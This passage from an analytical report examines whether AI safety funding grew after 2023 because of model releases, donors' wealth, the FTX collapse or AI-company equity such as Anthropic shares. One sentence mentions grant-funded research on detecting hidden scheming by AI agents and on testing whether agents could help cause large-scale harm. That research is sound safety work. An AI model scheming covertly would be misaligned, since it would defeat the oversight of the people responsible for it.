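| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | September 2023 | JueYan Zhang | Wealthy individuals | More than $30m raised to date |
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | AI companies, foundations and Tallinn | More than $10m |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt | $10m |
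| Frontier AI Fund | December 2024 | Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors | $20m raised in nine months |
| AI safety science programme | February 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m |

The founders' stated reasons vary in how closely they connect to AI progress. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Habryka (2023) mostly complained about existing grantmaking. After more than five years as a grantmaker at the LTFF and SFF, he thought applications were too complicated, answers took months, and donors often waited to see whether someone else would pay first. He wanted to give applicants an answer within 60 days, or within 14 on request.

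Habryka also wrote that a better process for funders seemed particularly important because he expected the recent rise in interest in AI risk to create many new donors. One commenter on the launch was confident that such donors were now available because of the shift in opinion, and guessed that an organised effort could raise at least $10 million. Lightspeed was therefore partly a bet that new donors would give, though Tallinn was still the primary funder of the first round.

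Manifund's motive had more to do with FTX. Its programme used regranting, in which a donor gives budgets to individuals who then choose the grants, as the FTX Future Fund had done on a larger scale. In May 2023, Manifund met an anonymous donor, known as "D", who liked the Future Fund's version and wanted to spend $1.5 million in this way. Manifund opened the programme with 14 regrantors, with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. It promised to decide faster and to draw on the regrantors' personal contacts, and noted in its review of the year that the collapse of FTX had made waits for grants especially long. It did not cite any model release as a reason for the programme.

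Still, $1.57 million of the $2.06 million that Manifund sent to projects in 2023 supported 27 projects in technical AI safety. One regrantor, Leopold Aschenbrenner, used a $400,000 budget to pay for computing and other costs of research on aligning language models. That research required experiments on capable language models, so the grant depended partly on AI progress, even though such progress was not among the programme's stated reasons.

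JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in September 2023. Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang* gives an early total of more than $10 million raised and $7 million disbursed. Manifund's later *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* reports more than $30 million raised and more than 150 grants committed. The fund says its purpose is to catch new opportunities in a rapidly changing field, including research, governance and audits of AI systems. This reason relates more closely to the model releases than Manifund's does, but it doesn't identify a particular model or show whether the donors would have given anyway.

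The AI Safety Fund is more explicitly connected to model releases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced it jointly on 25 October 2023, in a statement published in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The four companies had founded the Forum as an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund supports only research on state-of-the-art models that developers have already deployed, so its grants depend on releases. A later group of 11 grantees, listed in the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, received more than $5 million. Their projects include tools for detecting hidden scheming by AI agents and tests of whether agents could help someone cause large-scale harm.

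OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants for academic laboratories, graduate students, nonprofits and individual researchers on 14 December 2023. Topics included whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one and how to interpret what happens inside a model. The grants focused on systems more capable than any then available, so expectations about future models motivated the programme as much as the release of GPT-4 did.

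Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, took longer. In February 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 projects in foundational AI safety research. Manifund notes that the foundation concentrates on academic research and spends more of its AI budget on beneficial uses and faster progress than on safety.

### New money and old donors

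At face value, the seven programmes total roughly $90 million, over a period that runs into 2026. Open Philanthropy committed almost four times as much in 2025 alone. Some of the $90 million came from people who were already giving before ChatGPT was released.

Tallinn, Lightspeed's main funder, is the clearest example. Habryka described the programme as a kind of spinoff of SFF and a way to create competition between ways of distributing money from Tallinn and others. Its evaluators were separate from SFF's, so applicants got another chance. But money Tallinn gave through Lightspeed instead of SFF did not add to the field's funding. He may have given more in total because of Lightspeed, but there is no comparable SFF figure for 2022 to test this against. He also helped fund the AI Safety Fund, and Manifund funded its smaller regrantors' budgets mainly from an SFF grant.

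The companies' money was new to independent safety research, but companies had different reasons for giving than charitable donors did. A company that releases a model has a commercial and political interest in showing that outsiders can test it. If GPT-4 led OpenAI to pay for safety grants, that would support a link between releases and grants, but it would not show that a charitable donor changed their mind.

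About $62 million remains after excluding Lightspeed, the two programmes that AI companies helped to start, and the SFF share of Manifund's budget. Nearly all of it comes from AISTOF, Longview and Schmidt Sciences. Many of these donors are anonymous. An unfinished profile of AISTOF by Manifold Markets (2025) describes them as people who donate between $100,000 and $10 million a year. Some could be new to AI safety, and others might have given directly to the same organisations before the fund existed.

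Longview offers the best evidence that new money arrived. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, it launched a fund for AI and other catastrophic risks. That fund has since collected donations from more than 2,000 people and granted over $3.5 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, which concentrates on AI, raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and disbursed $11.1 million of it to 18 organisations. Some of the difference comes from the choice of donors, because the older fund was open to anyone while the newer one seeks people who can give over $100,000, but the difference is still large.

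The fund handles only part of the money Longview directs to AI safety, and that total grew by more than $30 million in 2025. Longview gave over $75 million across all causes that year. In hiring material that it later removed, Longview said it aimed to move $200 million in 2026.

Open Philanthropy, an older funder, helped pay for this expansion. It gave Longview $15,961,273 in general support in October 2024, two months before the Frontier AI Fund began, after an earlier general grant of about $4 million. Nothing indicates that this money went into the fund. But if it paid for the advisers who then recruited new donors, Open Philanthropy's decision to invest in recruitment explains some of the new giving that would otherwise be attributed to model releases.

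There is less evidence that releases increased the number of good applicants. More than 200 people asked Lightspeed for its faster decision, the open call on Manifund's website attracted 150 projects in 2023, and the AI Safety Fund received over 100 competitive proposals before choosing its 11 later grantees. Many people seem to have wanted to do the work, but the programmes had no earlier rounds against which to measure an increase.

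### Pledges from large foundations

The largest sums that foundations pledged for AI after ChatGPT mostly fall outside the definition of AI safety. In November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Packard, pledged more than $200 million for AI that serves the public interest. Their priorities were democracy and rights, workers, public-interest innovation, accountability and international rules. In October 2025 a coalition led by MacArthur and the Omidyar Network launched Humanity AI, with $500 million over five years for democracy, education, culture, work and security.

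Some grants from these pledges could count as AI safety funding, particularly those for accountability, international rules or security. But the funders announced no specific amount for catastrophic risks, so it would be wrong to add the full sums to the field's total. Packard also supported the AI Safety Fund, which shows that the two kinds of giving can overlap.

The pledges support the broader claim that AI progress attracts philanthropic money, but they weaken the claim that it attracts money for AI safety in particular. A foundation that learned from ChatGPT that AI would change society could conclude that the urgent problems were jobs, elections and civil rights. The foundations behind these pledges seem to have reached that conclusion more often than they turned to AI safety.

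### Small funds, broken promises and the FTX collapse

Several of the new programmes were short-lived. Lightspeed had planned more rounds, but none had followed by the time a forum user asked why Lightspeed Grants had not returned, recalling that decisions had taken much longer than promised. The AI Safety Fund appears to be winding down, and the Forum says it will use the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems. A release can still prompt a one-off round, but that round cannot explain a rise in funding that continues for years.

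Manifund's regranting lasted, but its budget barely grew. Manifund had raised $2.25 million when it announced its 2025 regrantors, only slightly more than it started with in 2023, even though stronger models had come out in between. It had also hoped that good grants would lead outsiders to add to regrantors' budgets, but in 2023 this rarely happened. Instead, about forty individual donors gave $95,000 to particular projects, and Manifund was surprised to have had no earlier relationship with many of them. These donors fit the idea that AI progress drew in newcomers, but the sums were tiny.

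Small grants can matter more than their size suggests. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* cites Timaeus, a research group that got its initial funding of $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. But Manifund chose this example to raise money, and Timaeus might have succeeded without the early grant. The regranting programme accounts for only a small part of the yearly totals.

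Some promised money never seems to have arrived. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, twice as much each year as the whole Schmidt programme. According to Manifund, the money appears not to have arrived, and the claim is no longer on the foundation's website. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which its founders announced in 2023 as a spinoff from the LTFF, has published no grant announcements on its website, though it contributed about $2 million to a joint funding round in 2026. Counting launches without checking for later grants therefore overstates what donors did.

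The dates are a bigger difficulty. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A fund that began in 2023 came after both events, so its start date can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of FTX's collapse. The collapse left grantees looking for money and made donors want alternatives. Manifund gave this as a reason for its programme, and D had come to it with the Future Fund's method in mind.

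At least four new funds had appeared between 2017 and 2022, before ChatGPT. Five programmes in 13 months is a faster rate, which supports the case that releases moved the money. But two of the five were projects of AI companies, one mainly used Tallinn's money and one set out to copy the Future Fund, so AISTOF is the only 2023 programme that may have brought in much money from new charitable donors.

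The later programmes are easier to separate from FTX, because Longview's Frontier AI Fund began two years after FTX collapsed. By then OpenAI had released o1-preview, and Longview's donors could have seen several generations of models improve. Technology shares also rose sharply in those years. Most of Longview's and AISTOF's donors are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether they had become more worried about AI or just richer.

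## The case that grants followed donors' fortunes

The largest AI safety donors are publicly known, and outsiders can track the value of their assets fairly closely. Dustin Moskovitz's fortune depended heavily on Meta shares. Sam Bankman-Fried, who funded the FTX Future Fund, made his money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Jaan Tallinn tied a public pledge to the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Meta shares and ether both fell sharply in 2022 and later recovered, so researchers can check whether grants rose and fell with them.

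### Why a few fortunes matter

Charities in general depend on the rich. *Economic Effects on Million Dollar Giving* reports that in 2000 the 0.4% of American families with incomes of $1 million or more gave 16% of charitable dollars. Funding for AI safety is far more concentrated. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million of the roughly $566 million given in 2025, or 72%, and most of that came from one couple. If Coefficient Giving halved its grants and nobody else changed theirs, the field would lose 36% of its income, compared with 0.5% if it had 100 equal donors and one of them did the same.

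A donor's spending rate is the share of their assets they give away in a year. Someone with $10 billion and a spending rate of 5% gives $500 million. If the assets halve and the rate stays the same, the budget falls to $250 million. To keep giving $500 million, the donor would have to double the rate to 10%, and the money would run out sooner.

How much sooner depends on investment returns. A donor who wants to spend everything over T years in equal yearly gifts can give A × i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)^−T) a year, where A is the value of the assets and i is the yearly return after inflation. At a 5% return over 30 years, $10 billion supports gifts of about $650 million a year, and $5 billion supports about $325 million. A donor who lost half of the $10 billion but kept giving $650 million a year would run out of money in about ten years.

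How long a donor plans for the money to last can affect yearly spending as much as a large market move. The same $10 billion supports about $802 million a year over 20 years but only $548 million a year over 50. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy considered roughly this range of years when it estimated its sustainable yearly spending in early 2023.

Open Philanthropy said in 2023 that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna plan to give away virtually all their assets within their lifetimes. Tuna told Stanford PACS that the couple, who have given more than $5 billion, were approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace that would use up their fortune in that time. If they had been giving more slowly than that, they would need to increase their grants to reach it, even if their wealth stayed the same.

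### How donors respond to gains and losses

Most donors don't give at a fixed rate. NBER's *Endowment Shocks and Charitable Donations to Higher Education* describes a study of gifts to American universities from 1997 to 2009. The economists compared donations with local incomes, house values and the share returns of companies in the same state, controlling for lasting differences between universities. A 10% fall in the companies' returns was associated with a 0.7% fall in donations, and a 10% fall in house values with a 1.3% fall.

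If that relationship held for larger losses, halving share values would reduce giving by only about 3.5%. But the study measured the average response of many donors, most of whom probably held few shares in local companies. Moskovitz had much of his fortune in one company, so the estimate is almost certainly too low for him.

The same study found that donors respond to need. After adjusting for changes in donors' own resources, it found that when a university suffered an endowment loss equal to 10% of its yearly operating budget, donors gave it 1% more the following year. Wealthy AI safety donors might similarly give more when another funder disappears, even if they have lost money themselves.

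Individual giving in the United States from 1968 to 2007 also responded more to stock market rises than to falls, according to List and Peysakhovich's *Charitable donations are more responsive to stock market booms than busts* (2011), which compared giving with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Pentera's *Stock Market Downturn May Affect Charitable Giving* relays possible reasons: donations may seem more valuable in a downturn, donors may feel pressure to match last year's gift, and people may find it easier to give away a windfall.

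This asymmetry makes the wealth explanation harder to rule out, because steady grants after the losses of 2022, followed by a large increase once markets recovered, would be consistent with it. Other estimates also show that American giving responds more to lasting changes in income than to brief ones. A founder who expected his company's share price to recover would have had little reason to cut his grants at once.

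### Good Ventures and Meta's share price

The assets available to Open Philanthropy fell by roughly half during 2022. Open Philanthropy wrote in its review of 2023 that much of the volatility, but by no means all, came from Meta's share price. By the time of that review, its assets had recovered about half of the loss and were about 25% below their level at the end of 2021. Moskovitz had continued to move money out of Meta, so later swings in the share price would affect the grants less.

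The best evidence that the loss changed a budget comes from global health. Good Ventures funds charities that GiveWell recommends, and Open Philanthropy announced the amounts as its assets changed.

| Year | Available assets, with the end of 2021 as 100 | Commitment to GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | $100m |
| 2021 | 100 at the end of the year | $300m |
| 2022 | About 50 after the year's losses | $350m |
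| 2023 | About 67 at the time of the announcement | $300m over three years |

In November 2021 Berger (2021) tentatively planned to give $500 million a year, while warning that a material change in assets could alter the plan. By July 2022 the case for giving was stronger, because GiveWell was on track to find at least $600 million in highly cost-effective opportunities instead of the expected $430 million. But in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, Berger and Favaloro (2022) set the total at $350 million, 30% less than planned, and said reductions in the asset base were one reason it was not higher.

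Open Philanthropy's total giving, by contrast, nearly doubled over about two years, to more than $750 million in 2023, although its assets ended the period about a quarter lower. The share of its assets it gave away must therefore have risen to around two and a half times its earlier level. The couple could increase grants this much despite losing wealth because they had been giving away only a small share of their fortune.

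Earlier promises may have delayed some cuts. About 75% of the money that Open Philanthropy expected to spend in 2024 on its own global health and wellbeing programmes came from budgets it had promised to programme officers in previous years. Under these multi-year budgets, a fall in share prices may not affect grants until the next budget decision, so comparing each year's grants with that year's share price could miss a real effect.

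### The rise and collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund started in February 2022 and gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety by August. That was a pace of around $60 million a year, more than twice Ajeya Cotra's estimate of Open Philanthropy's technical grants for 2022. Its grants included $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for alignment theory. It also gave AI Impacts, a research group, $250,000 for a survey about when AI would exceed human performance.

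The estimate stops in August because FTX's bankruptcy that November required many grantees to return money they had received in the previous three months. Other grantees had planned around promises that the Future Fund could no longer keep. Open Philanthropy helped some of them, and its capacity-building team sought applications from the affected groups.

Some of Open Philanthropy's grants in 2023 therefore replaced lost money. The Future Fund's $32 million in about half a year was roughly 70% of the estimated $46 million in AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in all of 2023. A count that began in 2023 would treat a replacement grant as new support, even if the grantee had no more money than before.

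Bankman-Fried's apparent wealth had also affected what other donors were willing to fund. Open Philanthropy helped pay for Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, at a time when FTX's large commitments made money seem plentiful and led Open Philanthropy to lower its standards. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy raised its cost-effectiveness bar for catastrophic-risk grants, which the venue would no longer have met, and later asked the charity that owned the venue to sell it.

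The collapse reduced the field's total funding, but Open Philanthropy also counted it as a reason to spend more on catastrophic risks, because the loss of the Future Fund had left stronger projects without money. The wealth explanation fits the Future Fund's grants very well, but it does not predict how the surviving donors would respond.

### Tallinn's pledge and the price of ether

*Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020) covered his giving from 2020 to 2024. From 2021 onwards, his minimum for each year was 20,000 times that year's lowest ether price. He measured his giving in "endpoint grants", which go to final recipients rather than intermediaries. He reported the results each spring, beginning with *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* (2021) and continuing with overviews for 2021 through 2024.

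| Year | Lowest price of ether | Minimum under the pledge | Endpoint grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | About half of what he gave | $4.3m |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4m | $22m |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9m | $23m |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8m | $44m |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42m | $51m |

Because the minimum was based on the year's lowest price, Tallinn could have covered it by selling 20,000 ether on any day of the year. Using the lowest price also hid much of the fall in ether's price during 2022, because that year's low was still higher than the low of 2021.

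The wealth explanation seems to fit the period as a whole. The lowest price of ether almost tripled between 2021 and 2024, and Tallinn's giving more than doubled. But the yearly changes match badly. In 2023 the lowest price rose 20% while his grants rose 91%, and in 2024 it rose 76% while his grants rose only 16%.

Tallinn's pledge did not require him to give more in 2024 than in 2023. If he had repeated his 2023 grants of $44 million, he would still have exceeded the minimum by $2 million. Every year he gave more than he had promised, so something besides the pledge's formula determined the final amounts.

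The Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals rose by 24% in 2024, while Tallinn's pledged minimum rose by 76%. The fund's totals don't exactly match his own giving, because he also gave through other programmes and had a co-funder in late 2023. Even so, if he had passed every gain in ether on to the fund, its totals would have risen much more steeply.

The pledge no longer applied in 2025. Tallinn had promised at least $10 million for that year's round, and the fund gave $35 million in all. Manifund reports that in the main round of 2026 he supplied $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million. Tallinn's 2026 contribution was close to the fund's total for 2025, so the large increase in 2026 came from Moskovitz.

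When a commenter asked Tallinn what he planned to do with the rest of his fortune, he said he had no plans. He wrote that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wasn't obvious what he should spend it on. A higher ether price does little to increase such a donor's grants unless somebody also finds more projects he wants to fund.

Ether was never his whole fortune either. He made money from the sale of Skype in 2009 and had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, including Anthropic and DeepMind, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). One estimate puts his net worth at about $900 million. If that is right, the $51 million he gave in 2024 was just under 6% of his net worth, so he could have given more without waiting for prices to rise.

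Gifts of cryptocurrency can transfer the price risk to the recipient. Fortune (2020) reported that Tallinn gave 350 ether to Faculty AI, a London company, for work on problems such as bias and privacy. That work falls outside AI safety funding, but the gift shows how much the timing of a sale can matter. 350 ether was worth about $251,000 at the lowest price of 2021 and $735,000 at the lowest price of 2024.

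### Vitalik Buterin's gift

Little of the largest cryptocurrency gift in the field appears in grant records. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, more than the 2025 total in Manifund's table of all AI safety funders. If the institute had granted the full amount evenly over 2022 to 2025, it would have given about $166 million a year, almost exactly what Open Philanthropy committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024.

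Some money did reach other researchers and organisations. The institute runs fellowships in Buterin's name for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and it contributed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's late-2023 round. But the institute does not appear in Manifund's 2025 table, and it is unclear how much of the gift became grants between 2023 and 2025.

The institute may have kept some of the donation for later or spent it on its own work, which a grants database would not show. It may also have raised less than the headline value, since selling a very large holding of a cryptocurrency can push down its price. Buterin's separate gift of $4 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2021 was much smaller, but it went straight to a research group. A donor's money can enter the field years before an intermediary turns it into grants, and some of it may never become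 grants.

### One loss, two different budgets

After the losses of 2022, Open Philanthropy made opposite decisions about its two portfolios, both funded by the same couple. In 2023 it cut its planned support for GiveWell's recommendations by 71%, from $350 million a year to $100 million. At the same time, it aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided it could find enough cost-effective grants.

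Part of the reason was how close each kind of grant was to Open Philanthropy's minimum for cost-effectiveness. Open Philanthropy compares global health grants with giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In July 2022 it required a grant to do about 1,100 to 1,200 times as much good per dollar, and in 2023 it raised the minimum to slightly more than 2,000 times. A malaria programme rated at 1,500 times would have qualified in 2022 but not in 2023, while a project rated at 5,000 times would have qualified in both years.

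Many of the GiveWell grants that depended on Open Philanthropy were near the cost-effectiveness threshold for funding. They often paid for programmes that could absorb much more money with only a small drop in cost-effectiveness. GiveWell had other donors for its best opportunities, and expected to raise $421 million from them in 2024, up from about $117 million five years earlier. Open Philanthropy could therefore save a lot of money by withdrawing from the remaining grants, which it expected to do less good per dollar.

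Catastrophic-risk projects had fewer other donors, especially after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy estimated that the number of projects it was willing to fund had been growing by about 50% a year, though it saw early signs of a slowdown. It kept the higher funding bar it had set after the collapse, so it did not plan to double spending by accepting weaker applications.

Wealth still influenced this choice, since Open Philanthropy listed the fall in its assets among its reasons for reconsidering how to divide money between the two portfolios. With more money, it might have increased its catastrophic-risk grants without cutting its GiveWell funding so deeply. But the fall in assets alone cannot explain why it would cut most of one cause's budget and double another's.

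A donor's AI funding equals assets × spending rate × AI's share of giving. If assets fall by 25%, the spending rate stays the same and AI's share doubles, AI funding rises by 50% even though the donor gives less overall. Someone who looked only at share prices would predict a cut.

AI's share grew a lot by 2025, when Open Philanthropy more than doubled its AI safety commitments. Its total giving grew by only about a third between 2023 and 2025, and outside donors supplied about a fifth of the 2025 total. These figures are based on rounded minimums, but they suggest that the couple's own giving changed little. Most of the extra AI money must have come from a larger share for AI or from the outside donors.

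Tuna's account also points to a change in priorities. She told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy she had cared most about global health and had felt less urgency about AI than some of her colleagues. She changed her mind because she saw AI progress speed up year after year and trusted the people closest to the work, rather than because of any single argument. Since she and Moskovitz decide how much money each portfolio receives, this change could have raised AI's share without any increase in their wealth.

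Giving a cause a larger share of the budget can increase its funding only so far, however. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026, about as much as it directed to all causes in 2025. Unless it has almost stopped funding everything else, it must also be spending at a higher rate, receiving more money from outside donors or drawing on a larger fortune.

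## Equity in AI companies as a source of safety grants

Several AI safety donors own shares in AI companies, which may have made them wealthier. If a donor sold such shares to fund a grant, both model releases and the donor's wealth would have contributed to it. But shares in private companies are hard to sell, and there is little sign that such sales funded grants from 2023 to 2025. The shares' rising value may still have made some donors more willing to spend other money.

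### Anthropic's value and its charitable shareholders

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Press reports put its value at roughly $4 billion in the spring of 2023 and $18 billion in early 2024. It had reached $60 billion by January 2025, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, reported in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* that a funding round in mid-February 2026 valued the company at $380 billion. The next round, in late May, valued it at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. About three quarters of that value appeared after February 2026, so it could not have funded grants in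 2025.

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, reports that he and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle to reinvest its returns. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* cites a spokesperson who told The New York Times that the couple had transferred the stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The transfer is well supported, but the $500 million figure is an estimate, and neither report identifies the nonprofit or any grant it has made.

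A stake of that size could account for only a small part of the growth in Open Philanthropy's grants. Spending 5% of $500 million a year would pay for $25 million in grants, or 14% of the $183 million by which Open Philanthropy's AI safety commitments rose in 2025. If the estimate reflected Anthropic's value in January 2025, the same shares would have been worth about $3.2 billion in February 2026, or somewhat less if new share issues had reduced the couple's percentage of the company. Spending 5% of that would provide about $158 million a year. The stake could therefore explain most of the 2025 increase only if the couple had foreseen much of the later rise in Anthropic's value and devoted all the extra spending to AI safety.

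Tallinn was another early investor in Anthropic, but his grants did not rise with the company's value. Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold between January 2025 and February 2026, while SFF's giving fell 15% in 2025.

FTX's stake in Anthropic never went to charity. The exchange had invested $500 million in the company before it collapsed. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold a stake for $884 million in 2024, and the proceeds went towards repaying customers, according to Mathews and Goldman. The $884 million may not cover every share FTX owned, but it was about 28 times the Future Fund's estimated AI safety grants. Bankman-Fried might have given some of this gain away if FTX had survived, but customers' claims came first in the bankruptcy.

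Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer valued the pledges at $37.8 billion, assuming that each founder owned 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion. By the time of Anthropic's stock market listing, Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at about $20 billion, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), which makes the pledges worth about $112 billion. In its stock market filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

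About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme that matches their donations of shares. For each share pledged, the company adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if they are newer. TechCrunch estimates that, at $95 a share, employees' pledges are worth about $23 billion and the company's match about $53 billion.

Publicly traded shares are a more plausible source of grants from 2023 to 2025, even leaving aside Moskovitz's Meta shares. The mostly anonymous donors behind Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund could have sold Nvidia shares, for example, on any trading day. In 2025, Longview directed about $60 million to AI safety and the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave about $15 million. Even if all of this money had come from gains on AI shares, it would have made up only 13% of the $566 million on Manifund's list for that year.

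### From a share to a grant

People who own shares in a private company cannot sell them on an exchange and often need the company's permission to sell them at all. After the shares rise in value, several steps must happen before the gain can fund a safety researcher.

| Step | What happens | Delay for Anthropic's shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Holding private shares | Each funding round sets a new value on paper | Often years |
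| Tender offer | Investors buy employees' shares in an organised sale | Less than two weeks from the February 2026 funding round to the opening of the offer |
| Initial public offering (IPO) | The company lists its shares on an exchange | About five and a half months from confidential filing to pricing |
| Lock-up | Existing shareholders wait before they can sell | Up to 180 days for most, up to 365 for the co-founders |
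| Donor-advised fund | The donor gives shares or cash and takes the tax deduction | No deadline for making grants |
| Grantmaking | A funder investigates, approves and pays | About two to nine months |

An employee who sells shares in a tender offer does not have to wait for an IPO, and a donor who has already picked a charity can give to it directly. According to Transformer, however, current and former employees first had the chance to sell in a tender offer in February 2026. They could sell up to $6 billion in shares, but buyers reportedly struggled to find people willing to sell. Many employees apparently expected the price to rise further. Keeping their shares delayed their donations but could eventually make them larger.

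An employee who gives to a donor-advised fund can take the tax deduction in a year of high income and choose the charities later. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but donor-advised funds don't. If employees had put shares into these funds before 2026, the shares would have counted as donations without producing any grants. The funds would also have needed to find a buyer for the shares before they could pay a charity in cash.

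Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. OpenAI had not yet gone public. It was likely to seek a listing in 2027 at the earliest, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

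Potential donors received little cash from the listing. Anthropic sold 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer, and existing shareholders sold fewer than 24 million, for about $2 billion. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

If an employee's lock-up lasts the full 180 days, it ends in mid-May 2027. A grant that takes another two to nine months would reach its recipient between July 2027 and February 2028. A co-founder who has to wait the full 365 days can sell in November 2027, and a grant would then arrive between January and August 2028. Co-founders may be able to sell some of their shares after about 180 days, and both lock-ups can end early after the company reports certain quarterly results. Even so, money from the IPO cannot have funded grants in 2025.

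### How unsold shares can raise spending

Donors can respond to a rise in their wealth before they sell anything. For example, a hypothetical donor has $10 billion in assets that are easy to sell and a $0.2 billion private stake in an AI company. The donor gives away 5% of their total wealth each year, or $510 million. If the company then releases a successful model and the stake rises to $2 billion, the donor's total wealth becomes $12 billion and their yearly budget rises to $600 million.

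The donor can pay the extra $90 million from the liquid assets. If those assets earn 5% a year after inflation, they can cover $600 million a year for more than 36 years without the donor selling any private shares. The donor can also approve a three-year grant now and sell shares later to pay the last instalment.

Total giving in this example rises by 18%. But if AI safety had been receiving $100 million a year and the donor gave it the entire increase, its funding would nearly double.

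A cautious donor would increase grants by less. A private company's valuation reflects what a few investors recently paid for a small part of it, and the donor might not be able to sell $2 billion of shares at that price. If the donor counted the stake at half its stated value, the budget would rise from $505 million to $550 million, an increase of $45 million. The donor might also spend too soon. If it spent the full extra $90 million a year for three years and the stake then fell back to $0.2 billion, it would have spent $270 million on grants that the shares could no longer fund, though a donor with $10 billion in other assets could absorb that.

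An employee whose wealth is almost all in private shares is far less able to give. To give away 5% of their wealth each year, someone with $20 million in shares and $200,000 in savings would need about $1 million, five times their savings. They would have to sell shares or find a lender who would accept them as security. Even a rich donor can have this problem if their liquid money is already committed to other grants.

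Moskovitz was closer to the first donor, and most of Anthropic's employees were closer to the second. Coacci puts Moskovitz's personal fortune at $10 billion and the foundation he shares with his wife at another $10 billion, so a $500 million stake in Anthropic would be about 2.5% of the total. The couple could easily have increased their grants without selling any of the stake. The indirect route is therefore possible, but no direct evidence shows that Anthropic's rising value affected their budget for 2025.

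Expected wealth from AI shares can also influence donors who own none. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, wrote about a possible wave of donations from Anthropic's employees, according to Transformer. He reasoned that if his favourite charities would soon have plenty of money, his own donations would help them more now than later, and he expected to take this into account when deciding what to give. A donor who reasoned this way would give earlier than planned, but Kaufman's post came too late to affect most grants in 2025.

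### The OpenAI Foundation and the $370 billion estimate

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns a large stake in OpenAI. It made no AI safety grants in 2025. Manifund expects it to give about $250 million in 2026, which would make it one of the largest funders in the field, but that figure is uncertain. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published a list of them by 1 November. The programme covers the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, so some of the grants may fall outside the usual definition of AI safety.

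The OpenAI Foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes by late September 2026, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund cites. OpenAI was still private then, so a nonprofit with a large stake in an AI company can make grants before that company goes public.

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in a May 2026 blog post that the AI companies' listings could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. She assumed that donors would give away 10% of these assets a year, or $37 billion.

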